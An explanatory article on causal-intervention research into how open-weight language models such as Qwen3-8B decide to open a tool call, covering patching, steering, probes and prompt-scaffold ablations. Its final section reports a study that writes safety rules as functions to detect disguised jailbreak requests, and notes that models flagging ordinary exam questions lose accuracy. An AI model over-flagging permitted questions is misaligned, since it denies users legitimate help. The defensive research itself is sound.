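# How language models internally decide to call tools: evidence from causal interventions

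## How a language model makes a tool call

Tool calling, also known as function calling, lets a large language model use outside software. On its own, a language model only produces text and has no access to today's weather, a company's database or the files on a user's disk. A developer can give it access to these by describing a set of functions in the prompt, the text that the model receives. The model can then write a tool call, which is structured text that names one of the functions and the values to pass to it. A separate program reads that text and runs the function. Assistants that search the web and agents that edit code both use tool calls.

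At each turn, the model either opens a tool call or answers in ordinary text. Here, *call decision* means which of the two it outputs, and doesn't imply that the model deliberates. Most researchers who study tool use give a model requests and score the calls it makes. In newer work, nearly all from 2025 and 2026, researchers change the numbers inside the model while it runs and check whether the call appears or disappears. This requires access to the model's parameters, so they use open-weight models, which anyone can download, mostly with between 4 and 24 billion parameters.

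### One call from start to finish

The main experiments in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) use a coding assistant with a single tool, `write_file`, which saves text to a file. The assistant runs on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with about 8 billion parameters.

The developer first writes a *tool schema*, a description of the tool in the data format JSON. It gives the function's name (here `write_file`), a few words on its purpose, and its parameters (here `file_path` and `content`, both required text). The schema contains no working code, and the prompt contains no other information about what `write_file` does.

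A *chat template*, a small script that ships with the model, then joins the schema, the instructions and the conversation into one long string and puts markers between the parts. A shortened version of the resulting prompt, without the markers, looks like this:

| Part of the prompt | Shortened content |
|---|---|
| Role instructions | You may call functions to help with the user's query. |
| Tool schema | `write_file`: "Write file." Parameters: `file_path` (text, required), `content` (text, required) |
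| Format template | For each call, give a JSON object with the function's name and arguments, between the two call markers. |
| User's request | Save the function body in `solve.py`, following this definition and docstring: … |
| Start of the reply | An empty reasoning block |

The role instructions, tool schema and format template, together called the *scaffold*, stay the same from one request to the next. These parts differ a good deal in how strongly they push the model towards calling a tool. In a realistic prompt, the scaffold and the request total several hundred tokens or more.

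One of the tasks concerns a Python function that checks whether a typed string such as "aaleex" could come from someone typing "alex" and holding some keys too long. If the model calls the tool, it writes a marker that opens the call, then something like the following, then a closing marker:

```json
{"name": "write_file",
 "arguments": {"file_path": "solve.py",
               "content": "def isLongPressedName(name, typed): ..."}}
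```

Nothing happens to the file until the developer's software finds the call in the output, looks up the function with that name and runs it with the two arguments. The software then adds the result to the prompt, and the model runs again on the longer text. Qwen's *Key Concepts* shows that in Qwen's format the result goes into a user message, between its own markers. The second run may end in a sentence telling the user that the file is ready, or in another call. Models sometimes write calls that the software cannot parse, and Qwen's developer guide *Function Calling* advises having a fallback ready.

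### The parts of a transformer involved

The models in this research are transformers, neural networks that predict the next piece of a text, called a *token*, from everything before it. A token can be a word, part of a word or a marker. For example, Qwen's tokenizer splits "tokenization" into "token" and "ization". As a rule of thumb, a token of English text covers three or four characters. Each token comes from a fixed vocabulary, which for Qwen has more than 150,000 entries. The model generates a reply by predicting one token, adding it to the text and predicting again.

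Inside the model, every token position has its own vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The network revises this vector in a series of steps, the *layers*; Qwen3-8B has 36 of them, and researchers number them from 0 to 35. The running vector is the *residual stream*. Two kinds of component write to it in each layer. *Attention heads* bring in information from earlier positions in the text. *MLP blocks* (the letters stand for "multilayer perceptron") work on one position at a time and compute something new from what has already arrived there. With $h_p^{(l)}$ for the vector at position $p$ as it enters layer $l$, the update is a plain sum:

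$$h_p^{(l+1)} = h_p^{(l)} + a_p^{(l)} + m_p^{(l)}$$

Here $a_p^{(l)}$ is the combined output of the layer's attention heads and $m_p^{(l)}$ is the output of its MLP block. Because these outputs are summed, a researcher can delete or replace one term and still run the rest of the model, which makes the later experiments practical. The sum also means that a component can weaken a signal in the residual stream only by adding a vector in the opposite direction.

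After the last layer the model converts the vector at a position into one raw score for each vocabulary entry, the *logit* $z_t$ of token $t$. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities:

$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Only the differences between logits affect the tokens' probabilities. If one token's logit is 2 higher than another's, the first token is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as probable.

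The first token of the reply depends on the vector at the last position of the prompt, the *prediction position*. In the Qwen3-8B prompt above, the token at that position is a blank line after the empty reasoning block. Only attention heads carry information from one position to another, so anything the request and the schema contribute to the first output token must reach the prediction position through them.

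### Reading the decision from the first token

Some models open a call with a dedicated token, the *call token*. The Qwen token list that a developer posted to the forum thread *How to understand the special tokens?* lists it as a single vocabulary entry, number 151,657. The Mistral and Granite models that Gong and colleagues also studied have their own call tokens. For such models, the call decision depends on whether the call token is the most probable first token of the reply. The *call rate* is the share of prompts for which it is.

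The test only works if the reply starts immediately, which in Qwen3 depends on the mode. In thinking mode, the model writes its reasoning between two markers before it replies. In non-thinking mode, the chat template inserts an empty reasoning block, and the model is trained to reply directly after it. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) reproduces the template code that does this. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team kept the empty block so that both modes would share one format and developers could turn reasoning off by supplying the block themselves. Gong and colleagues used non-thinking mode for Qwen3-8B, which let them measure the decision at one position, in a single pass through the model, without generating a reply.

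The main experiments simplify considerably by turning off thinking mode, which is Qwen3's default. In an example from Qwen's guide, a user asks for the temperature in San Francisco now and tomorrow, and the model has one function for current temperatures and another for temperatures on a given date. In non-thinking mode, it immediately writes two calls. In thinking mode, it first works out how to write the location, derives tomorrow's date from today's, and matches a function to each half of the question, then writes the same two calls. A first-token test on the thinking run would detect only the opening of the reasoning block. The call token comes later, and its probability depends on several paragraphs the model has just written.

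Ordinary text can also precede a call, as Qwen notes. The first-token test would count a reply that begins "I'll save that now" and then calls `write_file` as a text reply. If a model writes its calls as plain JSON, there is no dedicated token to look for. The test also counts a call token with a probability of 0.51 the same as one with a probability of 0.99, and an intervention can change the logit substantially without changing which token is most likely, so logits and probabilities are worth reporting alongside call rates.

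Gong and colleagues did not evaluate anything after the call token, including whether the call names a suitable tool, contains valid arguments or completes the task. Their only tool was `write_file`, so the model had no *tool choice* to make. In the temperature example, by contrast, the model must pick between two functions and write the location as city, state and country. Later turns add a further complication because the prompt then contains earlier calls and their results, and a good first decision can still end in a failed task. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore score the first decision and the follow-up separately in *RealControlBench*, a test of methods for controlling models.

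### Four questions behind "when to use a tool"

Whether a model "knows when to use a tool" can mean at least four things: whether a tool is needed, whether an available tool is relevant, whether the model should call now, and which tool it should name. The answers come apart in quite ordinary requests:

| Request | Tools on offer | Tool needed? | Relevant tool on offer? | Call now? | Tool to name |
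|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The year of the first Moon landing | Web search | No | Yes | No | None |
| The temperature in San Francisco now | Current temperature; temperature by date | Yes | Yes | Yes | Current temperature |
| Tomorrow's weather, from a shop's customer-service assistant | Order lookup | Yes | No | No | None |
| The temperature now, with no city given | Current temperature; temperature by date | Yes | Yes | Not until the user names a city | None yet |

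A model needs a tool when it cannot complete a task unaided. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, distinguish three reasons this can happen. The calculation may be too large for the model, which can manage 235 × 48 but not arithmetic in the trillions. The model may lack a fact, as with an event that the researchers invented for the test. Or the procedure may have too many steps to follow without error, such as a 20-iteration algorithm. To determine need, they make the model answer without tools, and if it fails, they label the task as one that needs a tool. A small model may therefore need a tool for a question that a large model can answer without one. A needed call may still be useless if the tool returns nothing helpful, so *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) treats need and usefulness as separate quantities.

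The `write_file` requests fit none of these three sources. Qwen3-8B can write a short Python function without help, but it needs the tool to change the file. When rewording the request makes the call disappear, the user has asked for something different, but the model's ability is the same. Findings from these requests therefore may not apply to cases where the model is unsure of a fact.

Relevance is how well the available tools match the request. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) gives the example of a model that can search student records and receives a question about grades. The tool seems related to the question but is the wrong one, so the model should say that it cannot answer.

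Even when a request needs a tool and a relevant one is available, the user may have left out a detail that the function requires, in which case the model should ask for it. Ross and colleagues built a test in which every request needs a tool, so any direct answer is made up. The correct response is a tool call for 1,295 of the 3,652 questions, a follow-up question for 1,062 and an admission that the model cannot help for 1,295. Calling is therefore correct only about a third of the time, even though every request needs a tool. The first-token test records only whether the model makes a call, so it cannot by itself show whether a text reply came from a missing tool, a missing detail or a judgement that no tool was necessary.

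Two errors are common when a model decides whether to call a tool. An assistant makes an *unneeded call* if it searches the web for the year of the Moon landing, which adds a fee and a delay when it could have answered directly. It makes a *missed call* if it has a temperature function but answers a question about the temperature in San Francisco with a plausible figure of its own. Users are less likely to notice a missed call, because the invented figure looks like a real one. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) compares each model's calls with what that model can answer alone and finds a mismatch on roughly a quarter to a half of the queries.

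## How an intervention shows that a component causes a call

Researchers can record every activation inside Qwen3-8B while it handles a request. Many activations will differ between requests that lead to a call and requests that lead to text, but the records alone don't show which ones the decision depends on. To find out, a researcher changes one activation mid-run, keeps the prompt and everything else computed so far the same, lets the later layers continue, and checks the first output token. If the model would have written text but now opens a call, changing that activation caused the difference, because the researcher changed nothing else.

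The methods differ mainly in how they change the original value. *Activation patching* replaces it with the value from a run on another prompt. *Ablation* replaces it with zeros or an average, and *steering* adds a chosen vector to it.

### Pairs of prompts that differ in one word

The choice of the other prompt determines what patching can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt locates the parts that track the language. Patching doesn't reveal components that do the same thing on both prompts.

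Gong and colleagues built *contrastive pairs*, two prompts that differ in one respect, here the verb of the request, and lead to different decisions. For Qwen3-8B, an *execution request* begins with "add", "build", "complete", "save" or "write", and an *analysis request* with "discuss", "explore", "inspect", "review" or "study". They kept only the 500 pairs on which the model called a tool for the execution request and wrote text for the analysis request, and set aside 200 of these for testing. Because the scaffold is word for word the same in both prompts, patching between them cannot detect a component that reads the format template identically in both runs, even if every call depends on that component.

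An older way to get a contrasting run is to add random noise to the vectors of the key words. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this with swapping the words for similar ones. When they looked for the layers that recall facts in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, noise gave a peak effect two to five times as high as swapping did. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that ordinary text never produces. Swapping "save" for "explore" avoids this problem, since a user might type either word.

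### Patching "Save" into "Explore"

One of the pairs uses the held-keys function from the earlier example. The first prompt begins "Save the function body in `solve.py`", the second "Explore the function body in `solve.py`", and the rest is identical. Patching takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the "Save" prompt and store the vector at the prediction position as it enters each layer. The most likely first token is the call token.
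2. Run it on the "Explore" prompt. The most likely first token is now ordinary text.
3. Run the "Explore" prompt again, and when the computation reaches layer 24, overwrite the vector at the prediction position with the stored "Save" vector. All other positions keep their "Explore" values. Layers 24 to 35 then run as usual, and their attention heads still read a prompt that says "Explore".

In the notation used above for the residual stream, a patch at layer $l$ and position $q$ is a single replacement:

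$$\tilde{h}_q^{(l)}(x_{\text{Explore}}) = h_q^{(l)}(x_{\text{Save}})$$

The *recovery rate* $r(l,q)$ is the share of patched analysis prompts on which the call token becomes the most likely first token. Gong and colleagues measured a recovery rate of 100% on the held-out pairs for layer 24 and the prediction position.

They repeated the patch at every layer, both at the verb's position and at the prediction position. Some results at the first and last layers are certain in advance. At layer 0, the prediction position holds the same token in both prompts, so patching it changes nothing, while patching the verb's position replaces "Explore" with "Save". After the last layer, patching the prediction position copies the output. The experiment shows where the effect moves from one position to the other between those layers. The patch works at the verb in early layers and at the prediction position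 in later ones, and by layer 24 patching the prediction position alone is enough.

Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, found a similar progression in four other models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. They gave the models short Python functions with misleading names or comments and asked for each function's output. The effect of a patch began at the changed words, passed through a few tokens in the middle, and ended near the last position.

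Like the call rate, the recovery rate depends only on which token ranks highest. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that when many components each contribute a little, such a measure can attribute the whole effect to the one that crosses the threshold. They prefer the difference between two logits, which Zhang and Nanda rescale so that 0 means the patch had no effect and 1 means it fully restored the original behaviour. A logit difference can also mislead, because it rises even when a patch only lowers the other answer's logit.

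### Sufficient and necessary

An activation is *sufficient* for a call if inserting it into a run that would have produced text causes a call instead. It is *necessary* if removing it from a run that would have produced a call prevents the call. Patching "Save" into "Explore" tests sufficiency, and patching "Explore" into "Save" tests necessity. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

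Suppose a call requires components A and B to both have their "Save" values. Patching only one of them into the "Explore" run doesn't produce a call, because the other still has its "Explore" value. Replacing either one in the "Save" run stops the call. If A or B alone is enough, then patching either one into the "Explore" run produces a call, and replacing only one in the "Save" run doesn't stop it.

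Patching in both directions matters because the two directions can rank components differently. Gong and colleagues patched single MLP blocks in Qwen3-8B. When they inserted a block's execution-side output into analysis runs, the call token's logit rose by 1.70 for the layer 25 block and by only 0.38 for the layer 29 block. When they made the opposite replacement in execution runs, the logit fell by 0.96 for the layer 25 block and by 1.58 for the layer 29 block.

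Ablation, which sets a component's output to zero, is a less precise test of necessity. Zero has no special meaning for most activations, so some researchers insert the component's average over a dataset instead. Both methods remove everything the component contributes, including effects unrelated to calling. If the call disappears, the component may have carried the decision, or the model may no longer process the sentence correctly.

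Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant, because in some models other attention heads take over when a researcher disables the head that normally does a job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup heads compensated for about 70% of the loss. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) reports something similar for features, the units into which a separately trained network decomposes an activation. GPT-2 small had to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. Removing a name's feature weakened the model's preference for that name by 0.7 logits, but with fifteen such features removed at once, the model still answered 98% of the test prompts correctly. GPT-2 small is much smaller than Qwen3-8B, so the figures may not carry over, but in either model a component can contribute to an output that doesn't depend on it.

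More than one set of components can be sufficient to produce a call. Gong and colleagues used an automated search to find 18 components of Qwen3-8B. Inserting these components' outputs from execution runs together into an analysis run restored the call score completely, but random sets of the same size restored 98% of it on average. The restoration is therefore very little evidence about those 18 in particular. They do matter, though, because replacing their outputs in execution runs reduced the score by 60%.

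Whether a set of components counts as sufficient also depends on the rest of the network, so a claim of sufficiency is incomplete without a description of what the other components are doing. In a second search, the researchers let only the highest-ranked connections between components carry execution-side values. With 2,000 connections, the graph already contained all 18 components but recovered essentially none of the score, while with 100,000 it recovered 81%.

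Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use a stricter definition of "necessary". They call a component necessary if the output on a particular prompt would have been different without it. Testing this requires deciding what to hold fixed when the component is removed. They regard patching in both directions as a practical step towards an answer, but not as proof. Such tests are fairly easy to run on a neural network because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with and without the change, which is impossible with a patient in a drug trial. But a researcher can remove a component by replacing its value with zeros, an average or a value from another prompt, and these methods can give different answers.

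### Steering, and why the control is a random vector

Steering leaves the prompt's own activation in place and adds a vector to it:

$$\tilde{h}_p^{(l)} = h_p^{(l)} + \alpha v$$

Here $p$ is the prediction position, $v$ is the chosen vector and $\alpha$ sets its strength, with a negative $\alpha$ subtracting the vector. Gong and colleagues use the average difference between execution and analysis activations as $v$. They add it to analysis runs to test sufficiency and subtract it from execution runs to test necessity. They express both effects as fractions of the original gap in the call token's logit.

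Adding a large enough vector may change the first token just by disrupting the computation, whatever the vector's direction. The control is therefore a random vector of the same length, added at the same layer and position. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen beforehand, so comparing the two shows whether the effect depends on the original vector's direction or only on its length.

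The random-vector control matters more in some experiments than in others. In one check at layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, Gong and colleagues got calls on 100% of analysis prompts with the fitted vector and on 18.7% with a random one. One layer later, the random vector produced no calls. They also tested requests that imply a need for a tool without using an action verb, subtracting vectors at 1.5 times the normal strength. In Qwen3.5-9B, the fitted vector stopped every call, but a random vector stopped 73.8% of them. Without the control, a reader would attribute the whole effect to the fitted direction, even though subtracting a random vector at that strength produces most of it.

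Comparison with a random vector cannot rule out every misreading. Changing "write" to "discuss" changes the model's decision and probably also the kind of text it prepares to write, and the average difference includes both changes. Joshi and colleagues therefore treat a successful steering vector as a way to control behaviour. Showing that the model represents a particular concept along that direction requires further evidence, such as transfer to different prompts.

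Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a subtler error that arises when researchers patch along a single direction instead of copying the whole vector. For example, an activation might have coordinates along two perpendicular directions. The first coordinate is 4 on prompt A and 0 on prompt B, but no later component uses that value. The second is 0 on both prompts, but a nonzero value would change the output. Patching from A into B along the diagonal between the two directions raises both of B's coordinates to 2. The second coordinate now has a value it had on neither prompt, so the output changes, even though the model uses neither direction to tell A from B.

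A search that optimises a direction for its effect on the output can easily find such a diagonal. The difference between the average activations on two kinds of prompt is safer, because it has almost no component along directions in which those activations don't differ. Makelov and colleagues also argue that patches to the residual stream, where Gong and colleagues intervene, are less prone to this error than patches inside an MLP block.

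### Estimating effects without running every patch

Each exact patch requires its own run of the model, which becomes impractical for tens of thousands of connections. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once from gradients. Let $M$ be the score of interest, such as a logit difference, let $a$ be a component's activation in the current run and let $a'$ be its value in the other run. The exact effect and the estimate are:

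$$\Delta = M(a') - M(a) \qquad\qquad \hat{\Delta} = (a' - a)\cdot\nabla_a M(a)$$

The gradient $\nabla_a M(a)$ is the slope of the score at the current activation, and the estimate assumes that this slope stays constant between $a$ and $a'$. According to *AtP* (2024), scoring every component on a pair of prompts takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass (the computation that supplies gradients in training).

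Attribution patching's assumption that the score changes linearly can fail badly. Suppose the score is the probability of a call, currently 0.001, and a patch would raise the call token's logit by 10 relative to the alternatives. The probability curve is almost flat at 0.001, so the estimate predicts a probability of about 0.011, while the exact patch would give about 0.96. Measuring logits instead removes this nonlinearity, but the layers between the patched component and the output are also nonlinear. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components account for 80% of the total error in GPT-2, so exact patches on a few components can correct much of the estimate. In practice, attribution patching is good for choosing which components to test with exact patching.

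*Direct logit attribution* measures only a component's direct contribution to the call token's logit. The model computes this logit by taking the dot product of the final residual stream with a fixed vector for that token. The residual stream is the sum of the components' outputs, so apart from a final rescaling, the logit is also a sum, and each component's direct contribution is its term in that sum. This excludes any effect the component has by changing the input of later components.

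Direct attribution and patching can rank attention heads in opposite orders. Gong and colleagues compared the two measures in Qwen3-8B, on a set of analysis prompts with a call rate of 3.6% before patching. The direct contribution of head 6 in layer 25 is only 0.06 higher on execution prompts than on analysis prompts, but patching its output raised the call rate to 40.4%. For head 11 in layer 33, the direct difference is 3.32, but patching lowered the call rate slightly, to 2.4%. Head 6 evidently acts through later layers, and later layers presumably offset the direct effect of head 11.

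### Why a probe is not enough

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. Gong and colleagues trained probes at the prediction position to distinguish execution requests from analysis requests. They recorded the first layer at which the probe's AUC exceeded 0.9, meaning the probe scores a randomly chosen execution request above a randomly chosen analysis request more than 90% of the time. The table lists that layer next to the layer where they intervened.

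| Model | Number of layers | First layer with a successful probe | Layer of intervention | Recovery rate there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 0 | 26 | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 1 | 24 | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 1 | 34 | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | 0 | 31 | 99.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 0 | 31 | 100.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 40 | 0 | 25 | 100.0% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 40 | 1 | 35 | 93.5% |

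In all seven models, the probe distinguishes the two kinds of request almost from the first layer. This is weak evidence of an early decision, because the requests differ in only one word, and the first attention layers can already pass information about that word to the last position, where the probe detects it. In Qwen3-8B, the two kinds of request hardly differ along the direction that later controls the call until about layer 15. Most of the difference appears between layers 20 and 23, well after layer 1, where a researcher using only the probe might have placed the decision.

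A later probe would have the same weakness, because a classifier can use information that the model doesn't use. Strong selectivity doesn't guarantee that a feature affects the output, either. Among Munigety's name features, the more selective ones tended to have smaller effects on the output (a correlation of −0.56).

A high recovery rate is weaker evidence when the intervention is close to the output. Layer 31 is the last layer in both Qwen3.5 models, so only that layer processes the copied vector before the output, and a recovery rate of 99% or 100% is close to guaranteed. The same result is more informative for Qwen3-8B, with 12 layers still to run, and for Mistral, with 15. The gap between the two columns doesn't measure how long a model takes to decide, because the researchers chose the layer in the second column and patches at later layers often work too.

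### How far a patching result reaches

Joshi and colleagues, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sort claims about a model's internals into three levels. Claims at the lowest level say that an activation is correlated with a behaviour, which a probe can show. Claims at the second say that changing the activation changes the behaviour on average over a set of prompts, which patching and steering can show. Claims at the highest say what would have happened on one specific prompt under a different intervention. Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at the next.

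In a pilot study, researchers compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", and the researchers attribute the mismatch more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

The results for the "Save" and "Explore" prompts show that, on held-out coding requests with this scaffold, replacing the vector that enters layer 24 at the prediction position makes Qwen3-8B open a call. They don't show that Qwen3-8B decides at layer 24, because the patch copies the result of all the earlier computation without showing how the model arrived at it. Gong and colleagues note that they have not worked out in detail how the model turns the scaffold and the wording into this state. The 100% figure also comes from pairs they had selected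 because the verb flipped the decision, so it doesn't measure how often changing the verb flips the decision in ordinary use.

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patching result is evidence only about the prompts the researcher used. Finding out whether it holds for other prompts takes new experiments, and the answer can differ between parts of the same model. When Munigety reworded the sentences given to GPT-2 small, patching the most important attention head worked almost as well as before. The name features still became active on the right names, but removing them had much less effect on the answer.

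## What in the prompt causes a call

Gong and colleagues measured the scaffold's own contribution, which patching between "Save" and "Explore" does not test. They deleted parts of the scaffold and recorded the probability that Qwen3-8B's reply would start with the call token. They then varied the user's turn and the tool.

### Deleting parts of the scaffold

For each of the 200 held-out coding tasks, the researchers wrote an analysis request and a neutral one. The neutral requests use the verbs "consider", "handle", "take", "use" or "process", which leave it unclear whether the user wants a changed file or a discussion. The table gives the mean probability of the call token.

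| Contents of the scaffold | Neutral request | Analysis request |
|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, tool schema, format template | 0.849 | 0.004 |
| Role instructions, format template | 0.952 | 0.411 |
| Role instructions, filler text as long as the schema, format template | 0.731 | 0.155 |
| Format template | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Role instructions, tool schema | $6 \times 10^{-7}$ | $8 \times 10^{-10}$ |
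| Tool schema | $2 \times 10^{-8}$ | $2 \times 10^{-11}$ |
| Role instructions | $9 \times 10^{-9}$ | $7 \times 10^{-11}$ |
| Nothing | $7 \times 10^{-16}$ | $1 \times 10^{-15}$ |

With the full scaffold, Qwen3-8B has a strong tendency to call `write_file`, even when the verb in the request doesn't imply a call. This tendency depends on the format template. Without the template, the probability of a call is close to zero. With only the template, which doesn't describe any function, it is close to one, even for a request to discuss `write_file`.

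The template explains how to write a call but doesn't include an instruction to make one. Without other instructions, the model could easily interpret it as a rule about the form of every reply. The role instructions say that the model "may" call functions, and adding them to the template lowers the probability of a call on analysis requests from 0.995 to 0.411. Perhaps the word "may" causes the drop. A researcher could test this by changing it to "must".

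The template is also the only part of the scaffold that contains the call markers. Without it, the model might still write a call as plain JSON, and the first-token test would count that as text. The near-zero values therefore show that Qwen3-8B stops opening calls in its usual format, but we would need to read the full replies to know whether it stops calling the tool altogether.

Gong and colleagues conclude that the template creates the tendency to call and the tool schema makes it sensitive to the request. Adding the schema to the template and role instructions lowers the probability of a call on analysis requests from 0.411 to 0.004, but on neutral requests only from 0.952 to 0.849. The role instructions also contribute to this sensitivity. Adding them to the template widens the gap between neutral and analysis requests from 0.005 to 0.541, and adding the schema widens it further to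 0.845. The reported results don't include the template and schema without role instructions, so they don't show how much the schema would contribute without them.

With only the schema as scaffold, the call token is about 900 times as probable after a neutral request as after an analysis request. With only the role instructions, the ratio is about 120, and with no scaffold the wording makes hardly any difference. This is some evidence that the schema affects how the model responds to the wording even when a call is extremely unlikely after either request.

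Deleting the schema also shortens the prompt, which could itself change the result, so Gong and colleagues replaced the schema with neutral text of the same length. Compared with no schema, this filler lowered the call probability for both kinds of request and left the gap between them almost unchanged, at 0.576. They take this to mean that both the length and the content of the schema matter. Length seems mostly to make calls less likely. Compared with the filler, the real schema raises the call probability on neutral requests from 0.731 to 0.849 and lowers it on analysis requests from 0.155 to 0.004.

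Something outside the prompt can also prevent a call. Developers sometimes force a model's output to match a fixed JSON structure by blocking every token that would break it. According to *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), the blocked tokens can include those that open a tool call. The model then cannot make a call, whatever the prompt contains.

### Turns without a task

In a separate set of 300 tasks, Gong and colleagues changed what the user wrote and kept the full scaffold, except in the last row, which has none.

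| User's turn | Call rate | Mean probability of the call token |
|---|---|---|
| Empty, a greeting or an unrelated question | 0.0% | At most 0.0005 |
| Task body alone | 32.3% | 0.331 |
| Neutral verb and task body | 86.7% | 0.855 |
| Analysis verb and task body | 0.0% | 0.008 |
| Execution verb and task body | 100.0% | 0.999 |
| Execution verb and task body, no scaffold | 0.0% | $7 \times 10^{-17}$ |

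The scaffold alone doesn't make Qwen3-8B answer a greeting with a tool call. The model has to receive something that looks like a task, and even then it usually answers in text if there is no request. This part of the evidence is thin because it comes from only one empty turn, one greeting and one unrelated question. The probabilities of a call are so low that another greeting would probably give the same result, but an unrelated question that mentioned a file might not.

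An execution verb without a scaffold has no measurable effect either. The call needs both.

Gong and colleagues call the model's default tendency a "scaffold-induced call prior". They argue that execution requests mostly preserve it while analysis requests suppress it. The call rates fit this description, since an execution verb adds only 13 percentage points to the neutral rate and an analysis verb removes all 87. But a rate that starts at 87% has little room to rise. Log-odds avoid this ceiling:

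$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

On this scale, the mean probabilities in the table correspond to about 1.8 for neutral requests, 7.3 for execution requests and −4.8 for analysis requests. The execution verb raises the value by 5.5 and the analysis verb lowers it by 6.6, so the two effects are fairly similar in size. This calculation is rough because the log-odds of an average can differ a lot from the average log-odds. The logits for individual prompts would give a better estimate. The behavioural results show that the model calls tools by default on coding tasks with this scaffold, but evidence that analysis requests account for most of the effect has to come from measurements inside the model.

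The size of the default also depends on which verbs count as neutral. "Process" and "handle" suggest acting on the code, while "consider" suggests thinking about it. An average of 87% could mean that all five verbs have similar effects, or that four nearly always lead to a call and "consider" seldom does. The sentence containing the verb in the prompt template also names the target file, so if the "task body alone" condition omitted that sentence, mentioning `solve.py` could account for some of the increase from 32% to 87%.

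### The same verb with a different tool

"Review" is one of the verbs that normally lead Qwen3-8B to answer in text. Gong and colleagues paired "Write" and "Review" with each of two tools, `write_file` and a new one called `submit_review`, and tested 100 requests per pair. With `write_file`, the model called the tool on 100% of the "Write" requests and 4% of the "Review" requests. With `submit_review`, it made a call on 100% of the "Review" requests and 34% of the "Write" requests.

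The effect of a verb therefore depends on how well it fits the available tool. "Review" discourages calls when the only tool writes files, because a review doesn't require a new file, but it doesn't discourage calls in general. The labels "execution request" and "analysis request" describe how a request relates to `write_file`, so a verb can move from one label to the other when the tool changes. A developer who replaces one tool with another can change what the same user request leads to.

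This also helps explain the scaffold results. Without a schema, the model has instructions for making calls but no information about what the tools do, and it gives the call token a mean probability of 0.41 on analysis requests. The `write_file` schema shows that the tool is little use to someone who wants to discuss a function. A `submit_review` schema would presumably make calls more likely when the user asks for a review, so a schema can either raise or lower the probability of a call.

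When the user asks for a function and the only tool submits reviews, the model still opens a call 34% of the time, which is harder to interpret. The default tendency to call may be strong enough to override the poor fit. The model may instead treat "write" as including writing a review, or be about to name a `write_file` function that it doesn't have. The first token would look the same in all three cases.

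The experiment doesn't separate a tool's name from its description or parameters, so it cannot show which of them the model relies on. It also doesn't show whether the model compares the tool's purpose with the user's goal or only finds details in the request that could fill the tool's parameters. The scaffold and crossover experiments both used Qwen3-8B, and Gong and colleagues caution that their account of how the decision forms may not apply to prompts built differently.

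### Writing an instruction as a function

In *Digging Into the Internal*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model follows an instruction better when the developer writes it as a function. For example, a developer who wants a chatbot to flag malicious requests can list the forbidden topics in ordinary text or describe each one as a function. If the topics are functions, a request for malware should lead the model to call the malware function, and the developer's software can treat that call as an alarm.

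The researchers wrote twelve rules in both forms, covering topics such as hate speech, fraud, malware, and unauthorised legal, financial and medical advice. They tested four open-weight models on WildJailbreak, a large collection of malicious requests, many of which hide their purpose in a story or other misleading text. To see how much the rules impaired ordinary use, they also tested the models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult questions from many subjects.

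| Model | Malicious requests detected: rules as text | Rules as functions | Relative gain | MMLU-Pro score: no rules | Rules as text | Rules as functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0% | 99.4% | 14% | 44.4% | 22.4% | 15.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 81.3% | 98.3% | 21% | 62.3% | 58.5% | 51.0% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 14.4% | 84.9% | 490% | 41.2% | 41.4% | 40.0% |
| Mistral-22B | 59.2% | 68.2% | 15% | 49.9% | 37.8% | 49.4% |

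Ji and colleagues report an average improvement of about 135%, which is the mean of the four models' relative gains. It is mostly due to Hermes-3-8B, which detected very little when the rules were given as text. The other three models improved by 17% on average. The mean gain across all four is 27 percentage points.

The detection test contains only malicious requests, so a model that raised an alarm every time would get a perfect score. The Llama models do badly on MMLU-Pro, which is an indirect check for false alarms. Llama-3.1-8B detects nearly every malicious request when the rules are given as functions, but its MMLU-Pro score falls from 44.4% to 15.1%. An exam question about law or medicine could resemble a request for forbidden advice. Ji and colleagues suggest that the Llama models are more sensitive to potential threats and that better-designed functions would reduce the loss. A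 general tendency to call functions could produce the same pattern. The format template alone makes Qwen3-8B open a call on coding requests that don't need one, and a similar effect in Llama would raise the detection rate without improving the model's judgement of what is malicious.

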